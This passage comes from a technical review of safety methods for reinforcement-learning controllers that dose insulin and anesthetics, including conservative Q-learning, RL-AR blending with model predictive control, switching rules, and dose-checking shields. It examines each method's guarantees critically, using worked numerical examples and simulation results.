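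A policy that meets the limit will provably, with high probability, stay in familiar states for a set number of steps. The proof applies to a particular kind of classifier, but the experiment used a simpler approximation because that classifier was too slow for so much data. Familiar states also include those of patients who later died, so the guardian makes the model's predictions more reliable in these states without making the states safe.

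### Propofol and ketamine

Cai and colleagues applied a similar idea to propofol in 2023. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning*, their policy-constrained Q-learning gives low values to doses outside the range that clinicians accept, and the resulting policy stayed close to clinicians' dosing while using less propofol in total. Both results are weak evidence of safety, because the method trains the policy to stay close to clinicians' doses, and using less propofol is an improvement only if patients remain adequately anesthetized.

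*Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines conservative Q-learning with fixed dose limits, using 614 records of burn patients aged 65 or older. The policy adjusts the propofol rate and recommends a rate for ketamine, another anesthetic. A final step caps propofol and ketamine at 100 and 20 µg/kg/min, respectively, and limits sudden changes. If the program has too little recent data or its estimates disagree, it makes no recommendation, which happened at 7.3 percent of decisions.

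| Policy | Unsafe actions | Broke a fixed dose limit | Time with mean arterial pressure of 65 to 90 mm Hg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | 6.8% | Not reported | 62.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 8.1% | 4.2% | 69.4% |
| Same, with fixed limits | 2.1% | 0% | 71.8% |

Yuan and colleagues partly credit conservative Q-learning for the zero in the last row. But the policy that broke the limits 4.2 percent of the time also used conservative Q-learning, so the fixed limits must explain the zero. Conservative Q-learning alone produced more unsafe actions than simple imitation. The limits did not seem to worsen blood pressure control, although all of these outcomes come from a model of patients fitted to old records.

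The reward in this study omits depth of anesthesia, which is a serious gap. It adds points for good blood pressure and subtracts points for inflammation, for propofol, and for ketamine above 10 µg/kg/min. A program that maximized this reward alone could cut propofol until the patient woke up. Keeping the policy close to recorded doses therefore has to prevent this, although the reward should have done so. The final policy used 12 percent less propofol than the imitation policy, partly replacing it with ketamine. Only 41 percent of the records had bispectral index readings, so it would be hard to check whether sedation remained deep enough.

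### Why common doses can still be dangerous

Clinicians' most common choice is sometimes dangerous. In the hazard analysis by Festor and colleagues, clinicians gave almost no treatment in 54 percent of decisions at a mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg. If a batch-constrained program had a state with the same mix of decisions and τ = 0.3, any other treatment would need at least 16 percent of the records to be allowed. If the remaining 46 percent were spread over so many doses that each fell below 16 percent, the program would have to ban them all and give almost no treatment.

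A program that stays close to the records also reproduces their faults. It may copy a decision that clinicians made for a patient who had chosen comfort care, or learn from doses that binning has distorted, as conservative Q-learning did in the simulated insulin trial.

A policy can also be close to clinicians' doses on average and still make rare, dangerous errors. If a policy gives 10 units too much once in 10,000 decisions and otherwise matches the recorded doses exactly, its average squared distance from them is 10² / 10,000 = 0.01. A policy that is wrong by a harmless 0.1 units every time has the same average. With a decision every five minutes, the first policy would give a potentially fatal dose about once every 35 days.

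TD3+BC and conservative Q-learning steer the policy toward clinicians' doses only during training, so neither method checks the dose when the finished policy treats a patient. Batch-constrained learning still blocks doses during treatment, but only those that clinicians rarely gave. It would therefore allow a common overdose and block an unusual dose that a patient needed in an emergency. Emerson and colleagues do not guarantee what their policy would do in a given situation, and they expect a real device to need separate safeguards to catch harmful doses.

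## Blending the learned policy with a model-based controller

Clinicians' records offer little guidance on dosing in a state that few recorded patients reached. A model predictive controller (MPC) can still calculate a dose for that state from its equations, so a program can mix the MPC's dose with the learned policy's at every decision, during treatment as well as training.

### Control regularization

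Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this kind of mixture for simulated cars and other machines. At each step, the machine carries out

action = [ 1 / (1 + λ) ] × learned action + [ λ / (1 + λ) ] × conventional action

At λ = 4, the learned action has a weight of 1/5 and the conventional controller's action has a weight of 4/5. The researchers mainly wanted to reduce the differences between training runs with different seeds. They proved that mixing multiplies the variance from training by 1/(1 + λ)², which is 1/25 at λ = 4. However, mixing also permanently biases the dose toward the conventional controller's choice. If that controller gives 1 unit of insulin and the learned policy has correctly found that 6 units is best, the patient gets only 2 units.

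In one test, the program balanced a pole on a moving cart. The conventional controller used masses and lengths that were wrong by about 60 percent, but mixing still beat learning alone. A λ of about 4 worked best. Smaller values gave poor results that varied widely between seeds, and larger ones left the program little room to improve. The researchers also tried adding the pull toward the controller to the training objective as a penalty. In theory this has the same best solution as mixing the actions, but it earned less reward and the runs still varied widely.

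Cheng and colleagues also let λ change during a run:

λ = λ_max · ( 1 − e^(−C·|δ|) )

Here C is a tuning constant and δ is the critic's latest prediction error, the gap between a Q-value and its Bellman target. A large error shifts control to the conventional controller. But a small error only means that two successive Q-values are consistent with each other, and both could be wrong.

### How RL-AR chooses a dose

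Tian and colleagues used this approach for insulin dosing in a method called RL-AR (reinforcement learning with adaptive regularization). A neural network learns how much weight to give the learned policy and the model-based controller in each patient state.

The MPC uses an estimated patient model with three quantities: glucose G, blood insulin I, and insulin's delayed effect X.

change in G per minute = −G·X + D

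change in X per minute = −p₂·X + p₃·(I − I₀)

change in I per minute = −n·(I − I₀) + dose

D is the glucose entering from a meal and I₀ is the normal insulin level. Every ten minutes, the MPC searches for the sequence of doses with the lowest glucose risk over the next 100 steps, or almost 17 hours. It searches only sequences that keep every dose and forecast glucose level within fixed limits.

The learner is SAC, which receives only the glucose level, its latest change and the time since the meal. A third component, the focus module, turns the same information into a weight β between 0 and 1. The pump then gives

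a = β · a_reg + (1 − β) · a_rl

where a_reg is the MPC's dose and a_rl is the learned one. Suppose the MPC calculates 1 unit and the learned policy 6:

| β | Dose given (units) | β / (1 − β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.005 | 999 |
| 0.95 | 1.25 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

Before treatment starts, the researchers train the focus module to output a β of at least 0.999 in every state, so the first doses are almost exactly the MPC's. Mixing the two controllers' doses also reduces the random variation from exploration. If SAC samples a dose 2 units above its mean, the patient gets only 0.1 units more at β = 0.95.

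### The equivalent penalty and the bound on return

The last column of the table connects RL-AR to regularization. Tian and colleagues proved that the average blended dose is the value of a that minimizes

(a − a_rl)² + [ β / (1 − β) ] · (a − a_reg)²

At β = 0.95, the penalty for departing from the MPC's dose is 19 times as heavy as the penalty for departing from the learned policy's dose, and the total penalty is lowest at 1.25 units. TD3+BC uses a similar squared penalty, but only during training, while RL-AR's penalty affects each dose the patient receives.

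They also derived a bound on how much return the patient could lose (or gain) compared with using the MPC alone:

| V_blend(s) − V_MPC(s) | ≤ K · (1 − β(s)) · | a_rl − a_reg |

V is the expected return from state s. The right-hand side goes to zero as β approaches 1 or as the two doses converge, as it should, but the bound is too large to be useful as a number. K includes the largest possible reward or penalty (100,000 in the glucose test) divided by (1 − γ)², multiplied by the number of possible states. At γ = 0.99, K is about a billion even before multiplying by the number of states.

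The proof also assumes that a small change in dose causes only a small change in reward. That is false at the edge of failure, where the reward suddenly drops by almost 100,000. The formula contains β only for the current state, although the return also depends on β in every state the patient enters later.

### Why β falls

The focus module learns from stored experience, like the rest of the program. For each stored state, training adjusts β to raise

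min( Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a) ), where a is the blended dose

If the critics estimate that a dose slightly closer to the learned one would be better, β falls a little. Suppose the best dose is 3 units, the MPC gives 1 and the learned policy gives 6. Accurate critics would move β to 0.6, which gives 3 units. As the learned policy improves, the best β falls further, reaching zero if the policy becomes optimal.

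The program has no stored experience to lower β in a state it has never visited, so β should stay near its starting value there. The focus module also learns slowly, at a sixtieth of the policy network's learning rate and a two-hundredth of the critics', which gives the Q-values time to improve before the learned policy has much influence.

Tian and colleagues compared a β that depends on the state with a single β for all states. Both versions reached a β of nearly zero after about the same number of steps, but the return improved much more steadily with the state-dependent β.

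### Failures in the first 100 episodes

Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR on a simulated patient who receives insulin, and on a more complex one who also receives glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. An episode ended and counted as a failure when glucose crossed a safety limit. The table shows the number of failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Insulin only | Insulin and glucagon |
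|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 |
| MPC | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 19.0 | 59.4 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 |
| SEditor | 6.8 | 74.6 |
| Residual policy learning | 7.8 | 5.6 |

SEditor trains a second network to change unsafe doses. Neither SEditor nor CPO has a model of the patient, so both had to cause failures before they could learn to avoid them. Both did much worse in the two-hormone task, where the controller has more doses to choose from and cannot observe 11 of the patient's 12 internal variables.

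RL-AR had the advantage of the estimated model, so the researchers repeated the comparison after training SAC, CPO and SEditor with that model as a simulator. This reduced their failures in the test patients but did not reliably prevent them. Only SEditor stopped failing, and only in the insulin-only test. The others still failed because the model they had trained on differed from the patient they then treated.

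After training, RL-AR brought glucose under control faster and with less oscillation than the MPC. It also achieved a higher return than SAC in both glucose tests.

### How hard was the test?

RL-AR's zero failure counts are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Tian and colleagues give numerical glucose limits only in the reward function, where they are 10 and 1,000 mg/dL. If the same limits defined failure, a patient could spend all night at a dangerously low 40 mg/dL without being counted as a failure.

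In the insulin-only test, a pump that never gave any insulin would also have had no failures. The meal adds glucose at a rate of 4·e^(−0.01t) mg/dL per minute, or 400 mg/dL in total. Starting from the normal level of 138, glucose would peak at 538, far below the failure limit of 1,000, so only an overdose can cause a failure. Giving no insulin would earn a poor return, however, so RL-AR's combination of no failures and a high return is still an achievement.

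The MPC also had the exact size and timing of the meal, because that part of its model was identical to the patient's. The test did not include unannounced meals, which are a major difficulty for real insulin controllers.

In the two-hormone test, the model's errors were mostly in the safer direction. According to the published parameters, each of insulin's three effects was only 19 to 56 percent as strong in the patient as in the model, while glucagon was about 1.7 times as strong. An MPC with these errors is more likely to leave glucose too high than too low.

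### When the patient differs from the model

The insulin-only patient was a better test in this respect, because insulin had a stronger effect in this patient than the MPC's model predicted. Its delayed effect took 139 minutes to fall by half, compared with 49 minutes in the model. The total effect of a dose is proportional to p₃/(p₂·n), which was 33 percent higher in the patient.

Tian and colleagues then made the mismatch worse by lowering p₂ and n, which makes insulin's effect last longer. RL-AR failed only when both were at or below three eighths of the model's values. At three eighths, a dose's total effect is 2.4 times what the MPC expects if p₃ is that of the original test patient, and 7.1 times if p₃ matches the model. A failure threshold of 2.4 would be worrying because the UVA/Padova adults' daily insulin needs differ more than fourfold, so a model fitted to someone in the middle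 of that range could be wrong by a factor of two for people at either end.

The MPC caused all of these failures. RL-AR gets its early safety from the MPC, so early on it cannot be safer for that patient than the MPC is. When the MPC kept failing, β fell quickly, the learned policy took over, and the failures stopped. This recovery is useful in a simulator, which can start another episode, but a real patient might not survive the first failure.

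Tian and colleagues suggest improving the model in future work by updating it from the patient's own data, but they warn that a few observations may not be enough to correct all of the parameters.

### How errors in the Q-values affect β

The policy network and the focus module learn from the same critics, so the focus module cannot act as an independent check on the learned policy. If the critics overestimate the value of a 6-unit dose, the learned policy moves toward 6 units and β falls, which brings the patient's dose closer to 6.

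The slow fall of β gives some protection because the patient would get 1.1 units, then 1.25, then 1.5, and the critics could learn from the results before the dose came near 6. This works best when harm grows gradually with the dose and appears soon afterwards. Insulin acts with a delay, which makes both conditions less certain.

In tests on a chemical reactor and a balancing pole, RL-AR's return early in training sometimes fell below the MPC's. Tian and colleagues suggest that overestimated Q-values in poorly learned states could explain this. The high β in those states limited the drop in return, and there were no failures.

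It is less certain that β stays high in rare states. The focus module is a neural network and does not count visits, so lowering β at a glucose of 110 mg/dL can also lower it at 75, even if the program has rarely encountered 75. The researchers' argument holds only if the network is flexible enough to give these states different values of β, and their graphs show β only in states the program visited.

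Once β is close to zero, the MPC's limits have almost no effect on the dose. The finished controller then carries the same risk of unforeseen doses as other learned policies, for instance when illness changes the patient's insulin needs. Developers could keep β from falling below, say, 0.3, but they would have to accept some of the lasting bias in Cheng and colleagues' method.

### Why a mixture can be unsafe

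The MPC checks its own dose against its limits, but the patient receives a blend of that dose and the learned policy's dose. Suppose that any dose above 2 units is dangerous in the current state. With an MPC dose of 1 unit and a learned dose of 6, the blend is safe only if β, the weight on the MPC dose, is at least 0.8. RL-AR does not enforce that minimum.

Small excesses can also add up. An extra 0.25 units every ten minutes comes to 1.5 units an hour. An MPC can reduce its later doses to compensate only if it tracks the insulin actually delivered, not just its own recommendations.

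A blend of two safe doses of the same drug lies between them and is normally safe too, but a blend of doses of two different drugs may not be. Suppose the MPC recommends a full dose of one sedative and the learned policy recommends a full dose of another. At β = 0.5, the patient gets half of each. If the drugs strengthen each other's effects, the combination could suppress breathing more than either full dose would alone.

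### Weighting by disagreement

The weight does not have to come from Q-values. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*, blended an insulin MPC with several learned policies and gave the MPC more weight when those policies disagreed. Its share of the dose is

σ²_learned / ( σ²_learned + σ²_MPC )

The first variance combines the randomness of each learned policy with the spread between them. The designers choose the second.

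Suppose the MPC recommends 1 unit, and both the MPC and each learned policy have a variance of 1. If five learned policies all recommend 6 units, the MPC's share is 1/2 and the patient gets 3.5 units. If they recommend 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units, their average is still 6, but their disagreement raises their combined variance from 1 to 9. The MPC's share rises to 9/10 and the dose falls to 1.5 units.

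This tests unfamiliarity more directly than β does, and the MPC always keeps some influence. However, the policies can all be wrong in the same way, as can the two critics in clipped double Q-learning. In the UVA/Padova simulator, the method achieved more time in range and less hypoglycemia than either its MPC or SAC alone.

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, object that the linear model in that MPC cannot capture all changes in glucose. Their program instead learns a neural network model of the patient from glucose and insulin data collected during training. The MPC uses this model to find good doses, which the learned policy uses as examples. If every candidate dose seems unsafe, a separate controller takes over. Virtual adults spent 72.51 percent of the time in range, 2.54 percent more than with the baseline,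 with no increase in severe high or low glucose.

A learned model removes the need for expert equations, but it makes the start of treatment more dangerous. Its forecasts are least reliable when the program has little data, which is also when the learned policy performs worst. RL-AR's model, by contrast, is usable from the first dose but never improves.

*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) adopts RL-AR as the part of a broader framework that covers systems where no failure is acceptable, even during training. The framework keeps the fixed patient model, so it has the same weakness.

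### Switching instead of averaging

A controller can avoid unsafe mixtures by using one dose or the other. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this for robots with a method called SOOPER. It uses the learned action only if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q_c(s, a) < d

where d is the limit on total cost, t is the number of steps so far, and Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if a trusted policy takes over after this action. The estimate is higher where the model is uncertain. If the sum reaches the limit, the trusted policy acts instead.

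For insulin, the limit might be 2.88 five-minute steps a day with glucose below 54 mg/dL. If the patient has already had 2 such steps and the learned dose is estimated to lead to 0.5 more, the total is 2.5, ignoring discounting, and the dose is acceptable. If the estimate were 1.2 more, the total would be 3.2 and the patient would get the MPC's dose instead.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode, but their assumptions are hard to meet for a patient. The trusted policy has to be safe under every model that fits the data, and RL-AR's MPC failed to meet this condition when the mismatch was large. The proof also requires known limits on how sharply the patient's condition can respond to a dose, and it assumes the full state is observable. They tested the method on simulated and real robots, where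 it was safer and performed better than the alternatives.

### Learning a correction to the MPC

*Residual MPC* (2025) and *Residual Policy Learning* (2018) use a simpler combination. The learned policy produces a correction, and the controller adds it to the conventional action:

a = a_reg + correction

RL-AR's formula has the same form if we write it as

a = a_reg + (1 − β) · (a_rl − a_reg)

Residual learning adds the full learned correction to the MPC dose, while RL-AR first multiplies the correction by 1 − β. With an MPC dose of 1 unit and a learned correction of 5 units, residual learning gives 6 units immediately, and RL-AR gives 1.25 units at β = 0.95.

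This explains the residual method's results in the glucose tests. The method started from a safe MPC, and with two hormones it failed far less often than SAC. But it still failed in 5.6 of the first 100 two-hormone episodes, because nothing limited bad corrections. *Residual MPC* uses the approach to improve how robots walk. Large early corrections matter less for robots, which can fall many times in a simulator while they learn.

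### Learning the settings of a conventional controller

Reinforcement learning can also adjust the MPC itself, by changing the equations that model the patient or its penalties for high and low glucose. The MPC still calculates every dose within its limits. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys and classifies this and other ways to combine the two methods.

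Training such a system is slow because the program must repeatedly solve the MPC's optimization problem and work out how each setting affects the solution. *MPCritic* (2025) addresses this with an architecture that can learn the model, the cost functions or both. It preserves the structure of the MPC, so the finished controller can still plan ahead and enforce its limits in real time.

An MPC that keeps its limits can still allow an unsafe dose if learning can change the model used for its forecast. Suppose glucose is 150 mg/dL, the MPC must keep its forecast at 70 mg/dL or above, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. The largest dose it can give is (150 − 70)/50 = 1.6 units. If learning wrongly changes the 50 to 20, the limit allows 4 units, enough to lower this patient's glucose by 200 mg/dL. Tian and colleagues also object that adjusting parameters cannot add an effect missing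 from the equations.

In *Precise Insulin Delivery for Artificial Pancreas* (2025), a learned policy adjusts 27 parameters of a fuzzy controller at every step. The controller combines several simple dosing rules according to how well each fits the situation. In simulation, this tuning made control more robust to changes in the size and timing of meals. But because so many parameters change at every step, the doses could be almost as hard to predict as if the policy set them directly.

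*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* gives learning a much smaller role. Its model predictive controller (MPC) tests many dose sequences on varied forecasts and gives extra weight to the worst results. In an optional version, a learned policy proposes some of these sequences but never chooses the dose. A dangerous proposal can reach the patient only if the MPC's forecasts and the fixed dose limits both fail to exclude it.

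## Shields that check each dose before it is given

A shield is a separate component that checks every dose the learned policy proposes before the patient receives it, and blocks or changes any dose it classifies as unsafe. Unlike a training penalty, a shield keeps working for as long as the policy is used to treat patients. It also works when nobody can interpret the policy. The protection depends on how well the shield distinguishes safe doses from unsafe ones.

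### A safety game against the patient

Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted them to programs that learn. The designers first write the safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", two rules for an insulin pump could be

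G( glucose ≥ 70 )

G( large dose → X no dose )

The second rule makes the pump give nothing at the step after a large dose.

The designers also need an abstraction, which is a rough model of how the patient can respond to each dose. It must cover every response the real patient might have, but it does not have to include probabilities. A program then treats dosing as a game in which the patient always responds in the worst possible way. It marks the unsafe states, then marks every state in which the pump cannot rule out the patient moving to a marked state, whatever dose it gives. It repeats the second step until it finds no more states to mark. The shield allows only doses that keep the patient in the unmarked states.

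This planning ahead is the main strength of the method. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before the edge. An insulin pump likewise has to limit insulin long before glucose is low.

In the insulin stacking example, a controller gave 7.6 units in an hour because it calculated each dose from glucose alone. Suppose the abstraction assumes that one unit lowers glucose by at most 50 mg/dL over four hours, and that nothing else lowers it. A state is safe if glucose would still be at least 70 after all the active insulin had worked. The largest dose that the shield allows is then

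(glucose − 70) / 50 − active insulin

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Active insulin (units) | Proposed dose | Largest safe dose | Dose given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 250 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 30 min | 240 | 2.45 | 2.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 60 min | 220 | 2.93 | 2.2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The total falls to 3.8 units. The shield does not change the first dose because that dose is safe. Alshiekh and colleagues call this property minimum interference. They describe placing a shield either before the policy, where it supplies a list of safe doses to choose from (here, anything up to the largest safe dose), or after the policy, where it corrects only unsafe doses.

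The guarantee holds for any policy, which is necessary if the policy keeps learning after approval. But it holds only if the abstraction covers how the patient actually responds. If one unit really lowers this patient's glucose by 80 mg/dL, the 3.8 units in the table are an overdose. Exercise can also lower glucose even when the pump is off, so designers who include it would have to assume a limit on its effect or let the controller recommend sugar. Otherwise the shield could not guarantee safety from any state.

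Most medical shields therefore use fixed rules, forecasts, or a check on how much evidence supports a dose, instead of the game and its proof.

### Fixed rules for insulin

The simplest insulin shield stops the pump when glucose is low. Commercial pumps have had this feature for years, and Kwon and colleagues built a more elaborate version to compare with their own forecasting shield. It has three rules:

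- Below 70 mg/dL, block all insulin and make the patient eat 15 g of carbohydrate.
- Below 100 mg/dL and falling, block mealtime and correction doses.
- Above 250 mg/dL with less than 2 units of active insulin, force a correction dose.

Rules like these are easy to inspect and need no model of the patient, but they are the same for everyone. The virtual patients in that study weighed between 24 and 111 kg, and 2 units of active insulin is far more relative to body weight for the lightest child than for the heaviest adult.

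A fixed formula can also scale a dose instead of blocking it. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, combined a formula of this kind with a reward designed for safety. They call the combination "proactive guidance + reactive correction". The reward is between 0 and 1 at every step. It is halved when glucose leaves the target range, and it is zero below 50 mg/dL. After the policy has chosen a dose, a safety module multiplies it by

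(glucose / 112.5) × (glucose / previous glucose)²

where 112.5 mg/dL is the level with the lowest risk score. The module stops insulin completely below 80 mg/dL. It also uses a factor of 0.8 after 8 p.m. and 0.6 from midnight to 3 a.m., because low glucose is especially dangerous during sleep. Without the night reductions, the formula works out as follows:

| Previous glucose | Glucose now | Factor |
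|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90 | 0.72 |
| 170 | 180 | 1.79 |
| 260 | 250 | 2.05 |
| 82 | 79 | 0 |

In the third row, glucose is already falling, perhaps because of earlier insulin, but the module still doubles the dose. The formula does not include active insulin, and neither does the policy's input, which is only the past hour of glucose readings. The safety module could therefore make stacking worse.

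This did not happen in the tests. In 30 virtual patients, the median time in range was 87.45 percent, compared with 76.53 percent for a PID controller that was given meal information. The median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.75 percent, and none of the patients had severe hypoglycemia. The largest dose in any three-minute step was 0.52 units.

The safety module's contribution to this is unknown, because Zhao and colleagues tested the system without their changes to the training algorithm but not without the module. The absence of failures is also weak evidence, because each patient had only one ten-day test. Zhao and colleagues compare their result with the 0.07 percent failure rate that Fox and colleagues reported for SAC, but even at that rate, 30 ten-day runs would have only about a 2 percent chance of including a failure.

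A reactive rule can miss a risky dose. In one simulated day, the policy gave its largest morning doses about half an hour before breakfast and the morning snack, apparently because it had learned the usual mealtimes. If the patient skipped breakfast, glucose would still be normal when the pump gave the dose, so the module would not stop it.

### Guardrails in infusion pumps

Fixed limits work better when the system being controlled is simple. *Transport physics‐informed reinforcement learning agents deployed in standalone infusion pumps* (Chandran Suja, Detry and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the flow of drugs through tubing rather than to their effects in the body. In intensive care, several drugs often share one catheter. The space between the pumps and the vein can hold ten times the volume of drug that a pump delivers in an hour, so a new dose rate may take more than half an hour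 to reach the patient. Clinicians sometimes run a pump fast to shorten the delay, and then have to guess when to slow it down.

A learned policy makes these adjustments using a model of how the drugs move through the tubing. A deterministic wrapper then checks its actions against fixed limits:

- Each pump must stay within its permitted flow rates.
- The drug concentration entering the tubing must stay close to its planned value.
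- The rate at which drug leaves the catheter must not exceed the prescribed rate by more than a set factor.

In bench tests with food dyes in place of drugs, the system took about 7.5 minutes to reach 90 percent of the prescribed rate, with almost no overshoot. Manual methods took up to 40 minutes or overshot by as much as 200 percent. With one drug, the learned policy did no better than a conventional optimizer, but with two drugs it did much better.

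The wrapper can be strict because fluid in a tube follows known equations and the designers can measure the tube. It does not check whether the prescribed rate is right for the patient. Chandran Suja and colleagues say further tests should measure how often the guardrails trigger and how well the system recovers afterwards.

### Forecasting the result of each dose

A predictive shield estimates what each possible dose would do before the pump gives it. Kwon and colleagues added one to their eight safe learning algorithms, seven of which had done worse on new virtual patients than on the training patient. They did not retrain the policies. At each five-minute decision, the shield works as follows:

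1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favors 15 g of carbohydrate and penalizes every insulin dose. This step needs no forecast.
2. If glucose is from 60 to just under 80, the shield makes no forecast and leaves the choice to the policy.
3. If glucose is 80 or above, the shield takes the few insulin doses that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every available meal size.
4. A neural network forecasts glucose for each pair over about two hours.
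5. The shield penalizes a pair if the forecast drops below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which is somewhat below 180.
6. The program chooses from the adjusted probabilities. If the shield found no problem, these are the policy's original ones.

A separate rule discourages all but the two lowest dose levels when glucose is between 70 and 180.

The forecasting network adapts to each patient without retraining. It produces several basic glucose curves and combines them with weights that best fit the patient's recent data. Its inputs include active insulin and the time and size of the next planned meal.

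Kwon and colleagues chose the threshold of 80 to leave a margin above the clinical limit of 70, in case the forecast is too high. They turned off the forecasts between 60 and 80 because small errors there made the shield repeatedly recommend sugar.

### What the theorem guarantees

The margin is the basis of a theorem. Kwon and colleagues call a forecast (ε, α)-reliable if, with probability at least 1 − α, it never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the forecast period. If the shield's threshold is 70 + ε, then for any dose it allows,

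P( glucose ≥ 70 throughout the forecast period ) ≥ 1 − α

Forecast glucose for an allowed dose never drops below 70 + ε, so if the forecast is too high by at most ε, true glucose never drops below 70.

With a threshold of 80, ε is 10 mg/dL. The theorem gives no value for α, and Kwon and colleagues did not measure it. They chose the margin as about twice the network's typical forecast error of 4.4 mg/dL, which came from simulated days held back from training. In a separate test on unseen patients, the errors were much larger:

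| Average forecast error (mg/dL) | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

Fitting the weights to each patient had reduced these errors by only 1 to 10 percent. In type 1 diabetes, the average error exceeds the margin in every age group. If the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, an average error of 30 mg/dL corresponds to a standard deviation of about 38 mg/dL, and the forecast would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 40 percent of the time. For adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump, the figure would be about 16 percent. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees very little when the errors are this large.

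It also covers one decision at a time. Suppose that α really were 1 percent. Over 48 decisions, or four hours, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.38

if the decisions were independent. They are not, because consecutive forecasts cover much of the same period and probably share the same errors. If all the failures happened together, the risk could be as low as 1 percent. If no two ever coincided, it would be 48 percent. To keep the risk over 48 independent decisions at 1 percent, α would have to be about 0.02 percent.

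### Forecasts compared with fixed rules

The shield did better in simulation than the theorem alone suggests. The table shows results for new virtual patients with type 1 diabetes under two of the algorithms. A low-glucose event means glucose below 70 mg/dL, and a high-glucose event means glucose above 180 mg/dL. The event percentages and time in range do not add up to 100, so the event percentages are not shares of time.

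| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.43% | 0.34% | 4.8 |
| CPO | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.83% | 7.11% | 6.0 |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.52% | 0.17% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.33% | 1.99% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.47% | 14.17% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.04% | 2.39% | 3.9 |

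The fixed rules prevented most low glucose but caused a lot of high glucose. Under PPO-Lag, high-glucose events increased sevenfold, and the overall risk index got worse. Kwon and colleagues trace part of this to a cycle in which a forced correction dose takes glucose too low, the next rule forces the patient to eat, and glucose rises again. A pump that only suspends insulin cannot start this cycle, so the result is not evidence against simple suspension.

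The fixed rules were still better at preventing low glucose, which is the more immediate danger. With CPO, low-glucose events were three times as common under the predictive shield as under the fixed rules. High-glucose events under PPO-Lag rose slightly with the predictive shield, from 1.99 to 2.39 percent, although Kwon and colleagues write that it reduced both kinds of event for every algorithm.

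The largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose by 14.2 percentage points (about 3 hours 24 minutes a day) with PPO-Lag and 13.5 with CPO. In type 1 diabetes, the six algorithms that improved gained an average of 6 points.

Kwon and colleagues argue that the shield helps more when patients differ more from those in training. But they trained separate policies for each type of diabetes, so it is unclear whether the type 2 patients differed more from those in training. The smaller forecast errors in type 2 diabetes are another possible explanation, but not a complete one, because the errors are just as small in patients without a pump, whose results were less consistent. PPO-Lag gained 4.5 points in that group, but glucose became more variable.

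Some averages combine training runs with very different results. Under CPO with the predictive shield, low-glucose events in patients without a pump averaged 9.7 percent across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 16.6, so at least one of those policies must have done badly even with the shield.

The shield's benefit depended less on whether patients followed its advice. PPO-Lag gained an average of 5.6 points across all types of diabetes when patients accepted every recommendation, and 5.0 when they accepted half. Kwon and colleagues picked the best penalty size for each condition, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

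### How a dangerous dose can get through

The predictive shield makes a dose less likely without forbidding it. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the dose's score before the program converts the scores into probabilities, which multiplies the odds of that dose by e⁻⁵, e⁻¹⁰ or e⁻¹⁵. Suppose the policy would choose a dangerous dose 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. With a penalty of 5, the program chooses the dangerous dose 5.7 percent of the time, or about once in 17 decisions. A penalty of 10 reduces this to 0.04 percent, and a penalty of 15 to 0.0003 percent. Kwon and colleagues chose each algorithm's penalty using results on validation data, and 5 was sometimes among the options.

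When glucose is already high, the published formulas also raise the probability of doses that the shield has not checked. At 200 mg/dL, every forecast begins above the upper threshold, so the shield penalizes all the checked doses equally and leaves the unchecked ones unpenalized. If the policy gave the checked doses a total probability of 98 percent and the others 2 percent, a penalty of 10 would raise the share of the unchecked doses to 99.8 percent. The code may handle this case separately, but the theorem applies only to doses that the shield has checked.

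In these tests, the simulator rejects all insulin doses when glucose is below 70 mg/dL, which reduces the gap between 60 and 80 to the range from 70 to 80. A patient whose glucose is falling needs a forecast most in that range. A real system without the simulator's rule would have no forecast and no firm block on insulin anywhere between 60 and 80.

Insulin also keeps acting after a two-hour forecast ends. Suppose glucose is 150 mg/dL, the policy proposes 2 units, and each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL at a steady rate over four hours. The dose passes the check because the forecast puts glucose at 100 after two hours, but after four hours it is 50. The shield would detect the fall along the way and could recommend sugar, but it could not remove the insulin already given.

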